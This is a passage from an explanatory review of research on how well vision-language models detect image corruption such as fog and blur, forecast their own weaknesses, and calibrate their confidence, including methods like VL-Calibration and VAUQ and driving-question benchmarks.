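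Switching to yes/no questions had the largest effect. Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box belonged to a named category, such as bicycle, once with the true category and once with a false one. As the fog thickened, the confident models answered "No" to nearly everything. That gives an accuracy of exactly 50%, since half the questions name the wrong category. At 1.95 m, the average answer probability was 1.00 for three of the four models and 0.92 for InternVL.

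A "No" can make sense here because it can mean that no bicycle is visible. Fauzan and Surya conclude that the question measures whether the model judges the object visible and is poorly suited to studying confidence. But vehicle software is likely to use such questions. If a model that behaved this way had to say whether anyone was on the crossing, it would answer "no" with near-certainty in fog that hid the whole road, and it would rarely choose "can't tell" if given that option.

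Even stated confidence depended on the question format, and the effect differed between the two models. InternVL's confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.40 on yes/no questions, closely tracking its accuracy, but stayed above 0.9 when it had to name the object. Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence fell when it had to name the object and rose to 1.00 on yes/no questions.

### Awareness or a response to a cue

The four confident models do show corruption awareness. They had the same fifth option, to abstain, in every condition, and they chose it on 1% to 4% of clear images and on 93% to 100% of images at 1.95 m. Only the picture changed, so something about it caused the difference. The evidence therefore supports only part of Fauzan and Surya's claim that the abstain option is "a cue, not a capability". DriveBench's mention test lacked this comparison with clear images.

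Qwen3-VL-2B received the same foggy pictures with both wordings of the cue, and on about a third of the questions at 7.8 m it declined to answer with one wording but not the other. The format of the question mattered even more, and a developer who asked only yes/no questions would conclude that the model couldn't detect fog at all.

In text-only models, choosing an "Unknown" option may be a weak sign of doubt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true/false logic questions that had definite answers. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly as strong an effect, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the extra option was removed,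 the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. That is above the 50% expected from guessing but below their usual accuracy of 79%, so they had at least tended to abstain on harder questions.

Ling and colleagues found a different pattern from the one in fog. Synonyms of "Unknown" made no difference, and the effect was strong on two-way questions and weak on four-way ones. The most likely reason is that "No" is a natural reply when nothing is visible, while "False" is no more natural than "True" for a logic problem that a model can't solve. The comparison suggests adding a meaningless fifth option to the fog study as a control. If models chose "Cerulean" in fog as often as "too unclear", they would be rejecting the four objects whether or not the fifth option gave a reason to.

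Models also differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer, regardless of the evidence. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a text-only test of eight models, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% on questions whose correct answer was among the options. Replacing that answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five points on average. Fog changed the abstention rates of the four confident models by more than 90 points, so their decisions about whether to answer depended far more on the evidence. SmolVLM2 resembles the models that abstained most in the Arctic test.

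The fog models may have chosen "The image is too unclear" because it describes a foggy picture, without assessing whether they could still name the object in the box. That would show only that they had detected and named the corruption. Boxing a near object and a far one in the same foggy scene would help to show whether a model was doing more than this. A model that judges whether it can answer should decline more often for the far object, while one that only describes the picture should decline equally often for both. The study has depth estimates for every scene, but its published results are averages over all scenes.

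### Why the standard fog levels look harmless

The ImageNet-C fog of Hendrycks and Dietterich hardly affected the five models when they answered the same questions. At level 5, the four confident models were still right on 94% to 97% of the images.

Fauzan and Surya converted the standard fog levels into metres by measuring how much of a photograph's contrast remained at each level, then finding the visibility at which their own fog left the same amount. The median visibilities for levels 1 to 5 were 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m. Accuracy had fallen half-way at 12 to 16 m. Even the worst standard level was equivalent to at least three times that visibility, so a benchmark limited to these levels would make these models look robust to fog.

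The levels are also uneven. Levels 3 and 4 have the same strength and differ only in how rough the cloud texture is. At level 5, visibility in the middle half of the photographs ranged from 33 to 96 m, because the texture doesn't vary with the depth of the scene. The conversion to metres is weakened by the fact that its contrast measure was adopted only after the measure chosen before the study had failed. The earlier measure used the spread of brightness in the picture, which the cloud texture increases, so it made level 5 clearer (152 m) than level 1 (128 m). The flat accuracy across all five levels doesn't depend on the contrast measure.

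Other studies have found the labels unreliable for other corruptions. Level 5 is too mild here, but *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models on 49 kinds of alteration. On one standard question set, the lowest level of glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by 8.1 points on average, while the highest level of darkening lowered it by 1.6. As the level of glass blur rose, the Qwen3-VL models' losses shrank from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points.

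Light corruption can also raise accuracy slightly. SmolVLM2's accuracy rose from 85% on clean images to 89% at the three mildest fog levels. Sui and colleagues report similar gains and warn that they can hide a growing mismatch between confidence and correctness. SmolVLM2's confidence barely changed in light fog, so its gain seems harmless, but a test limited to this range would have shown only the improvement.

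### A larger model that reports some doubt

Qwen3-VL-4B, the larger of the two Qwen models, was the only model whose stated confidence fell clearly when it had to name the object. Its stated confidence averaged 0.95 on clean images, 0.85 at 15.6 m, 0.72 at 7.8 m and 0.61 at 1.95 m. Its answer probability stayed at 0.84 or above. This looks like the reverse of what Ferdous found in the older Qwen2-VL family, where the larger model's answer probability became much better at exposing errors and its stated confidence improved only slightly.

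Fauzan and Surya decline to attribute the difference to model size, because the model families, degradations and measures all differ. The measures alone could account for it, so the two studies are consistent. Ferdous reports AUROC, whereas the fog result is an average over all answers at each visibility. A model could state lower confidence for every answer in thick fog and still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. Fauzan and Surya do publish AUROCs, but for the answer probabilities of three other models.

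The improvement is also limited. A stated confidence of 0.61 is closer than 0.90 to the model's actual accuracy at that visibility, 31%, but is still about twice as high. A threshold of 0.7 would block an answer with that confidence, but it would let through the average answer at 7.8 m, where only 41% are right. The result comes from 400 images and disappears on yes/no questions.

### What the metres depend on

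The visibilities are only as accurate as the estimated distances, and nobody has measured the true distances in COCO photographs. If the network placed everything twice as far away as it was, every visibility would be double its true value, and the half-way point of 12.4 m would really be 6.2 m. W would not change, because correcting the error would halve both of its visibilities. For the same reason, the finding that the standard levels miss the failure range would still hold.

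The figure of 12 to 16 m also does not carry over directly to a road. The formula depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, and the scenes in the study are typically about 14 m deep, so the models failed when visibility was roughly equal to the depth of the scene. By the same ratio, they would fail to see a pedestrian 60 m ahead at a visibility of around 50 to 70 m, and probably higher, because a distant person also covers fewer pixels than the large objects in the test. Fog that barely reduced the models' accuracy in the study could therefore hide a pedestrian a driver needs to see.

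Unlike real fog, the simulated fog has the same density everywhere and lacks the blur and glow that appear when droplets scatter light towards the camera. The models are small, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, and received images reduced to about 448 by 448 pixels, so larger models may stay accurate at lower visibility or report more often that they cannot see clearly. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

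It also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether a person would have named the objects at 15.6 m. *SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes some human judgements but uses a different physical scale. It renders a single person at 5.4, 10.8 and 23 m from a simulated security camera, distances derived from a standard for how many pixels per metre an observer needs to detect or recognise someone. For the night scenes, people judged a sample of 2,000 images and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest, so the benchmark distinguishes a person who is present from one whom a viewer could make out. It measures only whether models answer correctly, without recording their confidence or giving them the option to decline.

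## Asking models to predict their weaknesses, and training them to

Every signal discussed so far accompanies an answer or replaces it. An engineer might also want a forecast, such as how many questions a model would get right on images as blurred as a given sample. If the forecast were reliable, then before the model answered anything, a system could hand over a whole class of questions or request a sharper image.

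Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 33 models to predict their own weaknesses. Most models correctly predicted that blur and occlusion would lower their accuracy, but not by how much. Training can make stated confidence much better calibrated on the kinds of task it covers. There is less evidence that it improves calibration on degraded images, and the one training method covered here that used such images barely did.

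### Forecasts before the first answer

Kim and Moon tested 27 open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six commercial ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They sorted 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 kinds of task, such as counting, reading text and judging depth. For each kind, they gave the model its name, a one-sentence definition and two example questions with their images, then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind the model would answer correctly. They scored the forecasts on the 11 kinds where the benchmarks ranked models reliably.

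The open models predicted an average accuracy of 84% but scored 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated their accuracy, by 18 and 12 points. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy on finding small details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%.

To decide which questions to hand over, a system needs to know which are harder more than how hard they are on average. Kim and Moon compared kinds of task in pairs and checked whether each model had forecast lower accuracy on the kind it did worse on, giving more weight to pairs with a large gap. The open models' forecasts were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions based on the other open models' average accuracy were right 94% of the time. When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, models chose correctly only 42% of the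 time, and two-thirds of their replies named the kind that came first in the prompt.

The 52% depends partly on the example questions. With four other sets of examples, the forecasts picked the harder kind in 58% to 68% of pairs, so the models may have a little more insight than the 52% suggests, though no set brought them near 94%. The models predicted their own weaknesses better when asked to forecast for "a typical vision-language model" (59%) than when asked to forecast for themselves.

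### Shared difficulty and a model's own weaknesses

The 94% figure shows that what is hard for one model is mostly hard for all of them. A model could therefore forecast well just by reflecting that mathematics is hard, without any information about itself. Kim and Moon remove this shared part with two linear regressions. For each kind of task a, let yₐ be the model's accuracy, pₐ its forecast and Rₐ the average accuracy of the other open models:

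yₐ = α + βRₐ + eₐ

pₐ = α′ + β′Rₐ + dₐ

The residual eₐ is how much better the model does on that kind than expected from the other models' results, and the residual dₐ is how much higher its forecast is than expected from those same results. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two residuals across the 11 kinds. It is zero if the forecasts follow only the shared difficulty, and positive if they tend to be higher where the model is unusually strong than where it is unusually weak.

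The table shows three kinds of task for GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model that Kim and Moon chose as typical. Accuracies and forecasts are in per cent, and residuals are in percentage points.

| | Actual accuracy | Other models' average | Residual, accuracy | Forecast | Residual, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution search | 76 | 66 | +8 | 82 | −4 |
| Text recognition | 81 | 72 | +6 | 98 | +13 |
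| Visual mathematics | 52 | 57 | −5 | 82 | −6 |

Over all 11 kinds of task, the partial correlation is +0.33. Nearly all of that comes from text recognition, where the model is unusually good and forecasts an unusually high score. The published residuals for the other ten kinds show almost no relationship. The model is also unusually good at high-resolution search, for example, but its forecast is on the low side. With so few points, one model's correlation can depend on a single kind of task, so the average over many models is more informative.

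For the open models, that average was +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. With the other sets of examples, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.05. The forecasts therefore contain little, if any, information about how a model differs from the others.

### Forecasts for degraded images

To test predictions about image quality, Kim and Moon showed the model three example questions with their images at one level of degradation and asked it to predict its accuracy on 100 such questions. The tasks were text recognition, high-resolution search, recognising attributes such as colour, and reading values from charts. The degradations ranged from mild to extreme. For instance, grey rectangles covered between 20% and 95% of the image, and the lowest resolution kept one pixel in 32 along each side. For comparison, they also raised the number of objects in counting questions, which makes the task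 harder without damaging the image.

At each level, they compared each model's predicted drop in accuracy with its actual drop. They also checked whether the other open models' average drop predicted a model's actual drop better than its own forecast did. The table gives counts of open models.

| | Models tested | Forecast a fall of at least 10 points | Forecast almost no change | Forecast too large a drop | Did worse than the other models' average drop |
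|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| Occlusion | 25 | 23 | 1 | 18 | 25 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| More objects to count | 27 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 23 |

According to Kim and Moon's description of the prompt, only the example pictures changed between levels of a degradation. That the models' forecasts fell as the degradation worsened is therefore good evidence that they noticed the corruption, even though the prompt didn't name it or offer an option to abstain. Fewer models forecast a drop for JPEG compression, where the actual drops were also small.

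Under blur and occlusion, most models predicted too large a drop in accuracy, and many predicted a drop to zero. Actual accuracy stayed above zero because a model can still guess correctly on multiple-choice questions. A forecast of 0% for an almost entirely covered image may be a fair judgement of what is visible that ignores lucky guesses. That mistake would do little harm to a gate. Overestimating the effect of mild blur would do more harm, because the gate would withhold answers that the model could have got right. The published counts don't separate these two errors.

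On counting, in contrast, every open model forecast a smaller drop in accuracy than it showed, and 22 of the 27 forecast nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. Models seem to lower their forecasts when a picture looks damaged, but not when an undamaged one is difficult. This is the familiar gap between detecting a bad image and judging whether an answer is reliable.

Across blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the open models' forecasts of their own drops were on average 15 points further from the truth than a baseline that used the other models' average drop. GPT-6.1 Terra's forecasts were only 2 points worse than this baseline, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 3 points worse. On lower resolution, they beat the baseline by 0.5 and 1.1 points respectively. The baseline was easier to beat there because these two models start about 20 points above the open ones on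 full-resolution images and fall to the same level, so the open models' average drop is a poor estimate of theirs.

The models made these forecasts with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, and some of the error may come from having to give a number immediately. Kim and Moon repeated the tests on two open models with reasoning turned on. Averaged over lower resolutions and larger object counts, the gap between forecast and actual accuracy shrank from 32 to 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 37 to 29 for Gemma-4-31B.

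Even so, degrading the images changed the forecasts much more than it usually changes the confidence a model states after a single answer. In Fauzan and Surya's thickest fog, for example, Qwen3-VL-2B still stated an average confidence of 0.90. The comparison is loose because the degradations and tasks differ, but asking a model about a batch of images before it answers may reveal a sign of corruption that asking about a finished answer does not.

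### What five answers reveal

Kim and Moon also had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it assigned to its own answers. Across the open models, the partial correlation between this average and actual accuracy was +0.26 (interval +0.18 to +0.34), compared with +0.12 for the forecasts. Using all the questions of each kind raised the correlation to +0.36. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions gave a correlation of about zero, so the signal is specific to each model.

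With five questions per kind, token probabilities gave a partial correlation of +0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra, the two commercial models that return them. The same models' forecasts scored −0.03 and −0.45. Confidence stated in words right after each answer did no better than a forecast, at +0.13 for the open models.

Answer probability was also somewhat informative about degraded images. Kim and Moon tested it only on lower resolution, using 20 questions per level and the 16 open models that receive fewer visual tokens from a smaller image. Its partial correlation with each model's own loss of accuracy was +0.23. For the forecast drops, the correlation was +0.13, with an interval that includes zero.

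These correlations are real but weak. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and the signal was of little use when Kim and Moon used it to decide which kinds of task to hand to a stronger system. They scored the order in which tasks were handed over on a scale from −1 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, with 0 for a random order. Ordering tasks by answer probability on five questions scored 0.11, while ordering them by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. An engineer choosing which tasks to withhold from a model would do far better consulting published results for similar models or testing the model itself on labelled examples.

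### Training a model on its own results

Models may forecast badly because nobody has told them how well they did before. Kim and Moon added 15 of a model's earlier answers to the prompt and marked each as right or wrong, and the average error of the forecasts fell from 22 to 12 points. The same answers without the marks reduced it only to 19. The models mainly learned how often they had been right, since the error was also 12 when the prompt gave only the count of correct answers.

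Kim and Moon set a harder test by fine-tuning models and checking whether they could forecast their accuracy on tasks left out of the training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash on about 1,600 prompts at a time. Each prompt asked for a forecast or a choice between two kinds of task or image condition, and the correct reply was based on the model's real results. The material covered 31 narrower kinds of task and 109 image conditions.

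The trained models learned how well they perform overall. On unseen kinds of task, forecasts that had been 13 to 16 points too high came within about 2 points of the truth on average. On unseen image conditions, the overestimate shrank from 15–33 points to 3–9. As a control, Kim and Moon trained each model on another model's results, and its forecasts moved towards the other model's performance instead.

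But when asked which of two unseen kinds they would do better on, the trained models were right in only 48% to 68% of pairs, while going by the other models' average gave the right answer in 94% to 96%. On pairs of unseen image conditions, the trained models were right in 66% to 70%, hardly better than the 59% to 68% before training.

Training helped more than those choices suggest when Kim and Moon ranked tasks by the models' numerical forecasts. Training raised the score for handing over tasks in that order from 0.10 to 0.59 on the scale from −1 to 1, with most of the gain coming from GLM-4.6V-Flash. Training on another model's results gave 0.49, so much of what the models learned was probably which tasks are hard for all models.

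In a separate run, Kim and Moon trained the same three models to predict how much a particular degradation would lower their accuracy. Each prompt showed an original image beside its degraded version, and the models had to choose the lowest resolution or heaviest compression that kept the loss of accuracy within a set limit. Their choices were on average 1.7 levels from the best one before training and 1.0 levels away afterwards. Choosing by the other models' average accuracy drops came within 0.7 levels. Training can therefore teach a model roughly how much image quality it needs, at least when it has a clean copy for comparison, which a camera in fog does not supply.

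### Probing the hidden states

A model might hold internal information about its weaknesses that neither prompting nor training brings out. Kim and Moon looked for this information with linear probes on the hidden states of the three models just before each stated a forecast. The probes predicted the models' accuracy on unseen kinds of task and image conditions.

For kinds of task, no probe reliably detected anything specific to the model. For image conditions, the probe for GLM-4.6V-Flash reached a partial correlation of +0.44, but probes on the other two models' hidden states predicted GLM's results nearly as well (+0.35 and +0.33). Most of the signal therefore probably came from the images and questions, which all three models received. Kim and Moon point out that they had little data and cannot rule out that better probes would find more.

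These probes predicted accuracy, and the probe that He and Chen trained predicted whether a question was answerable. A direct test of detection would be to train a probe to separate clean images from corrupted ones, then try it on kinds of corruption left out of the training, since a probe trained only on blur might learn to recognise only blur.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Some researchers have instead trained models to state better confidence in each answer. A single number has to cover two kinds of failure, since a model can misread the picture or reason badly from a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore train a model to give two confidences from 0 to 10, one for what it saw and one for its reasoning. They rescale these to v and r, which lie between 0 and 1, and combine them with the harmonic mean:

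Φ = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so sound reasoning can't make up for a picture the model could hardly read. If v is 0.2 and r is 1.0, Φ is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

The training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies to each question and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a reply is

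R = A − 2(Φ − A)² − 0.4(v − S)²

Here A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the first term rewards correct answers. The second term penalises the gap between overall confidence and the outcome. If a model is right 70% of the time on some type of question, stating 0.7 minimises the average squared gap, at 0.21. Stating 1.0 would raise it to 0.30.

The third term trains the visual confidence v towards a target S. Nobody has labelled which image descriptions are correct, so Xiao and colleagues estimate S from the model's own probabilities. They hide 80% of the image and use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depended on the picture. They also measure the entropy of the words with the full image, which is low when the model gives one word most of the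 probability at each step. S is high when the change is large and the entropy is low.

S is only a rough guide to whether the description is correct. On 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, S separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75. Xiao and colleagues also rescale S within each batch of training examples, so it measures how a description compares with the others in the batch. A batch of uniformly poor images would still produce some high targets.

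The training set had 12,000 questions, mostly from mathematics and science, and the tests covered 13 benchmarks. The table gives the averages for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, using stated confidence throughout.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 4B, strongest earlier method | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 8B, original | 61.0% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
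| 8B, strongest earlier method | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.76 | 0.07 |

The comparison with the earlier method is fairer because that method had already brought most of the gain in accuracy, and higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't change. VL-Calibration still clearly improves on the earlier method. The target for visual confidence appears to be essential, because splitting the score in two without it left the 4B model's ECE at 0.16.

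Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a benchmark of mathematical questions. Without them, the original 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The model trained with VL-Calibration fell from 0.83 to 0.22, low enough for almost any gate to withhold the answer. Every question in that training had come with an image, so the effect extended to a situation the training had not covered.

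A missing image is an extreme case, and the study reports no results for degraded test images. Xiao and colleagues did use blur and noise, but only during training, in place of the hidden patches when computing S. The resulting models were nearly as well calibrated as the main one on ordinary test images. In principle the method should suit degraded images, because hiding most of an already unreadable picture changes little and so gives a low S. But these results don't show whether visual confidence would fall gradually in fog.

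### Confidence that hardly depends on the reasoning

A good calibration score doesn't show where a model's confidence comes from. Yang and colleagues had found that the original Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence was only weakly tied to its reasoning, and they ran the same kinds of test on VL-Calibration. They also replaced part of each model's text with an alternative and measured how much the model's confidence changed.

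In the swapping test, another model wrote five new versions of the image description or the reasoning, and Yang and colleagues also tried different answers. For each version they recorded the probability of every confidence score from 0 to 10. They then compared the resulting distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no scores in common. If one version gives a score of 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and another gives each score with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.07. Yang and colleagues count distributions as nearly unchanged when the divergence is at most 0.1.

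By that standard, new image descriptions left confidence nearly unchanged in about 40% of comparisons for the original 4B model and 82% to 90% for the VL-Calibration model. New reasoning left it nearly unchanged in 18% to 23% of comparisons for the original model and 34% to 48% for the VL-Calibration model.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the instructions required the new descriptions and reasoning to stay consistent with the image and keep the same final answer. A careful judge would also report similar confidence in two valid arguments for the same answer. The divergence also ignores how far apart the scores are. If the same probabilities fell on 9 and 2 instead of 9 and 8, the divergence would still be 0.07, although average confidence would have dropped from 7.6 to 5.5.

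Yang and colleagues' other test avoids both problems. They inserted one error into a good description, a good chain of reasoning or a correct answer, and measured how much the average confidence fell on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three kinds of error, it fell by 0.059 for the original 4B model and 0.053 after VL-Calibration, and by 0.084 and 0.065 for the 8B model. A separate model shown both versions picked out the faulty one only 72% to 76% of the time, so some of the errors were hard to find. Even allowing for that, a drop of about 0.06 is small for a false statement in the argument.

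Hiding the whole written description and reasoning gave a similar result. It lowered the original models' confidence by 0.043 and 0.079 but slightly raised the calibrated models' confidence, by 0.012 and 0.018. The interval for the smaller calibrated model includes zero, so the safest interpretation is that its confidence did not depend on the text.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can do well on both calibration and AUROC by recognising which questions it usually gets wrong, without checking its work on any of them. Yang and colleagues instead cast doubt on the explanation given for VL-Calibration's two scores. A low visual confidence may mean that the model often misreads pictures on this type of question, so an engineer should be slow to conclude from it that the model has found a fault in this particular description.

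For corruption awareness, the image matters more than the text written about it. Yang and colleagues left the picture and the final answer visible when they hid the reasoning, so confidence could still depend on either. Xiao and colleagues' test without images suggests that it depends on the picture. If a model's confidence fell as the image became harder to see, it could still help decide when the model should answer, even if it didn't depend on the model's own description. Neither study tested this on degraded images.

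The training may also not carry over well to other kinds of questions. Yang and colleagues tested the calibrated models on two sets of more general visual questions, MM-Vet and GQA. The 4B model's calibration error rose slightly on both, from 0.32 to 0.35 and from 0.20 to 0.22. The 8B model's error fell, but only to 0.34 and 0.25, far above the 0.07 in Xiao and colleagues' tests. AUROC hardly changed in any of the four cases. Road scenes differ even more from mathematics problems than these questions do, so VL-Calibration's published scores are a poor guide to how it would behave in a car.

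### Training on noisy images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, included corrupted images in training. For each of 1,936 questions, they paired the image with a noisy copy, using a separate network's attention maps to decide where to add the noise. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning to be more confident on the original than on the noisy copy.

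Du and colleagues compute a confidence score from token probabilities. At each step of the reply, they average the negative log probabilities of the k most likely tokens, then average the results over the whole reply. They describe a lower score as more certain, but their reward treats a higher score as more certain. The second interpretation fits the formula, because when one token dominates, the others become very unlikely and push the score up. With k = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

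Besides points for a correct answer and the right format, the reward has two parts:

α tanh(β(C − C′)) + (2A − 1)C*

C is the score on the original image, C′ is the score on the noisy copy, and C* is a rescaled version of C. A is again 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and α and β are constants. The first part is larger when confidence drops more from the original to the copy. The second part adds C* when the answer to the original is correct and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

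Du and colleagues tested the result on competition mathematics with four kinds of degradation. The table shows the change in confidence score relative to the original images, along with ECE in percentage points and AUROC.

| | Change in confidence, before training | Change in confidence, after training | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0 | 0 | 64.6 → 62.2 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
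| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 66.2 → 63.8 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 | 66.2 → 65.1 | 0.54 → 0.56 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 65.0 → 64.2 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 65.4 → 63.1 | 0.60 → 0.62 |

The training made the model's confidence much more sensitive to the picture, and the effect spread from noise to three degradations not used in training. This is the clearest sign so far that researchers can train a model's confidence to reflect image corruption. But the calibration error stayed above 60 points in every condition, and the AUROC did not improve noticeably on noisy images, the kind used in training. Although confidence fell on degraded images, it did not become a much better guide to which answers were wrong.

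This is probably because the reward increases when the model's confidence drops on the noisy copy, whether or not the model can still answer the question from it. The part of the reward that links confidence to correctness uses only the original image, so the model never learns when a noisy copy is still good enough. Applying a squared penalty like Xiao and colleagues' to answers on the noisy copies would change that incentive, because the model would then lose reward for stating low confidence in a correct answer.

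## Driving models under glare, fog, blur and lens occlusion

DriveBench did not record the models' confidence, and the studies that did mostly used photographs of dishes, everyday scenes and exam questions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and confidence on driving questions, with clean images and with four kinds of corruption. The researchers work at the Technical University of Munich, Mercedes-Benz and the University of Massachusetts.

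Accuracy and confidence often changed in different ways. Sometimes corruption barely affected a model's accuracy but made its uncertainty score a worse guide to which answers were wrong. On one set of questions, the score was close to useless even with clean images.

### Five models and four sets of questions

The models have at most 10 billion parameters, because a model in a car has to answer quickly on limited hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general VLMs. DriveFusionQA-4B had extra training on questions about driving. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B is a vision-language-action model, meaning it plans a path for the car as well as producing text. NVIDIA developed it mainly for planning, so its answers to questions don't show how well it would drive.

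| Question set | What it asks about | Questions used | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingVQA | French driving-theory tests, with two to four options | 1,000 | The right option |
| NuScenes-QA-mini | Which objects are present, how many, and what they are doing, from several cameras | 1,117 | A free-text answer that GPT-4 accepts |
| STRIDE-QA Bench | Distances, directions and counts over consecutive frames | 1,000 in most runs | For positions, a distance within 25% and a heading within 10° |
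| Open Spatial Reasoning | The layout of a scene in three dimensions, from one camera | 50 | The right option |

Software generated the corruptions, following an earlier driving test called the Unstructured Scene Benchmark. Glare is a bright spot at a random position that turns the pixels at its centre white. Fog is a layer of random noise blended in at 40% to 80% opacity, regardless of how far away objects are. Motion blur smears the image sideways over 15 to 34 pixels, and lens occlusion replaces two to four oval patches with a heavily blurred version of the same area. The software chose the strength at random for each image, so the results can't show how much corruption there must be before a model starts to fail.

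### Why low entropy can mislead

Mammen and colleagues used an uncertainty score called VAUQ (vision-aware uncertainty quantification) to tell right answers from wrong ones. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from the entropy of the model's answer, averaged over all the steps of the answer. Entropy is low at a step when one token has most of the probability.

Low entropy is a poor sign of correctness when the language prior is strong. A model that relies on its prior answers "red" with very low entropy when asked the colour of a stop sign painted blue. Park and colleagues measured the effect with 300 questions, each paired with one picture that fits general knowledge and one that contradicts it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on the pictures that fit and 0.48 on those that didn't. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures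 were 0.68 and 0.45.

VAUQ therefore adds a measure of how much the answer depends on the picture. The model's attention weights indicate which patches of the image it drew on most while answering. The method hides those patches and computes the entropy of the same answer again:

I = H(masked image) − H(full image)

score = H(full image) − α × I

H is the average entropy, and α is a constant that weights the second measure. A high score means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

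For example, two answers might both have an entropy of 0.2, with α set to 2. Hiding the important patches raises the entropy of the first answer to 1.0, so I is 0.8 and the score is 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.4. It raises the entropy of the second only to 0.25, which gives a score of 0.1. The two answers are equally reliable by entropy alone, but VAUQ rates the second as riskier because hiding the relevant part of the picture barely changes the model's uncertainty.

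VAUQ raised LLaVA's AUROC from 0.48 to 0.70 on the pictures that contradict general knowledge, and did not lower it on the others. It took 0.73 seconds per answer with that model, compared with 13.6 seconds for a method that samples several answers.

In principle, VAUQ should suit corrupted images. If fog has hidden a pedestrian, masking that part of the picture removes very little, so I stays small and the score stays high. But Park and colleagues did not test it on corrupted images, and they chose α separately for each model and set of questions, from 0.1 to 2.0. Mammen and colleagues used 2.0 throughout, the top of that range, so a low AUROC in their results may come partly from this setting. They also give no AUROC for entropy or answer probability alone, so it is unclear whether VAUQ did better than a simpler signal.

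### Glare and the confidence that stayed put

Glare did the most damage on NuScenes-QA-mini, where the models have to find and count objects. The table shows each measure with clean images and then with glare. The last column is an estimate of average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE. It is exact if the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, and slightly too high otherwise.

| | Accuracy, % | AUROC of VAUQ | ECE, points | Average confidence, % |
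|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 92 → 93 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 0.65 → 0.52 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 74 → 78 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 0.64 → 0.55 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 93 → 93 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 69 → 67 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 0.62 → 0.55 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 59 → 58 |

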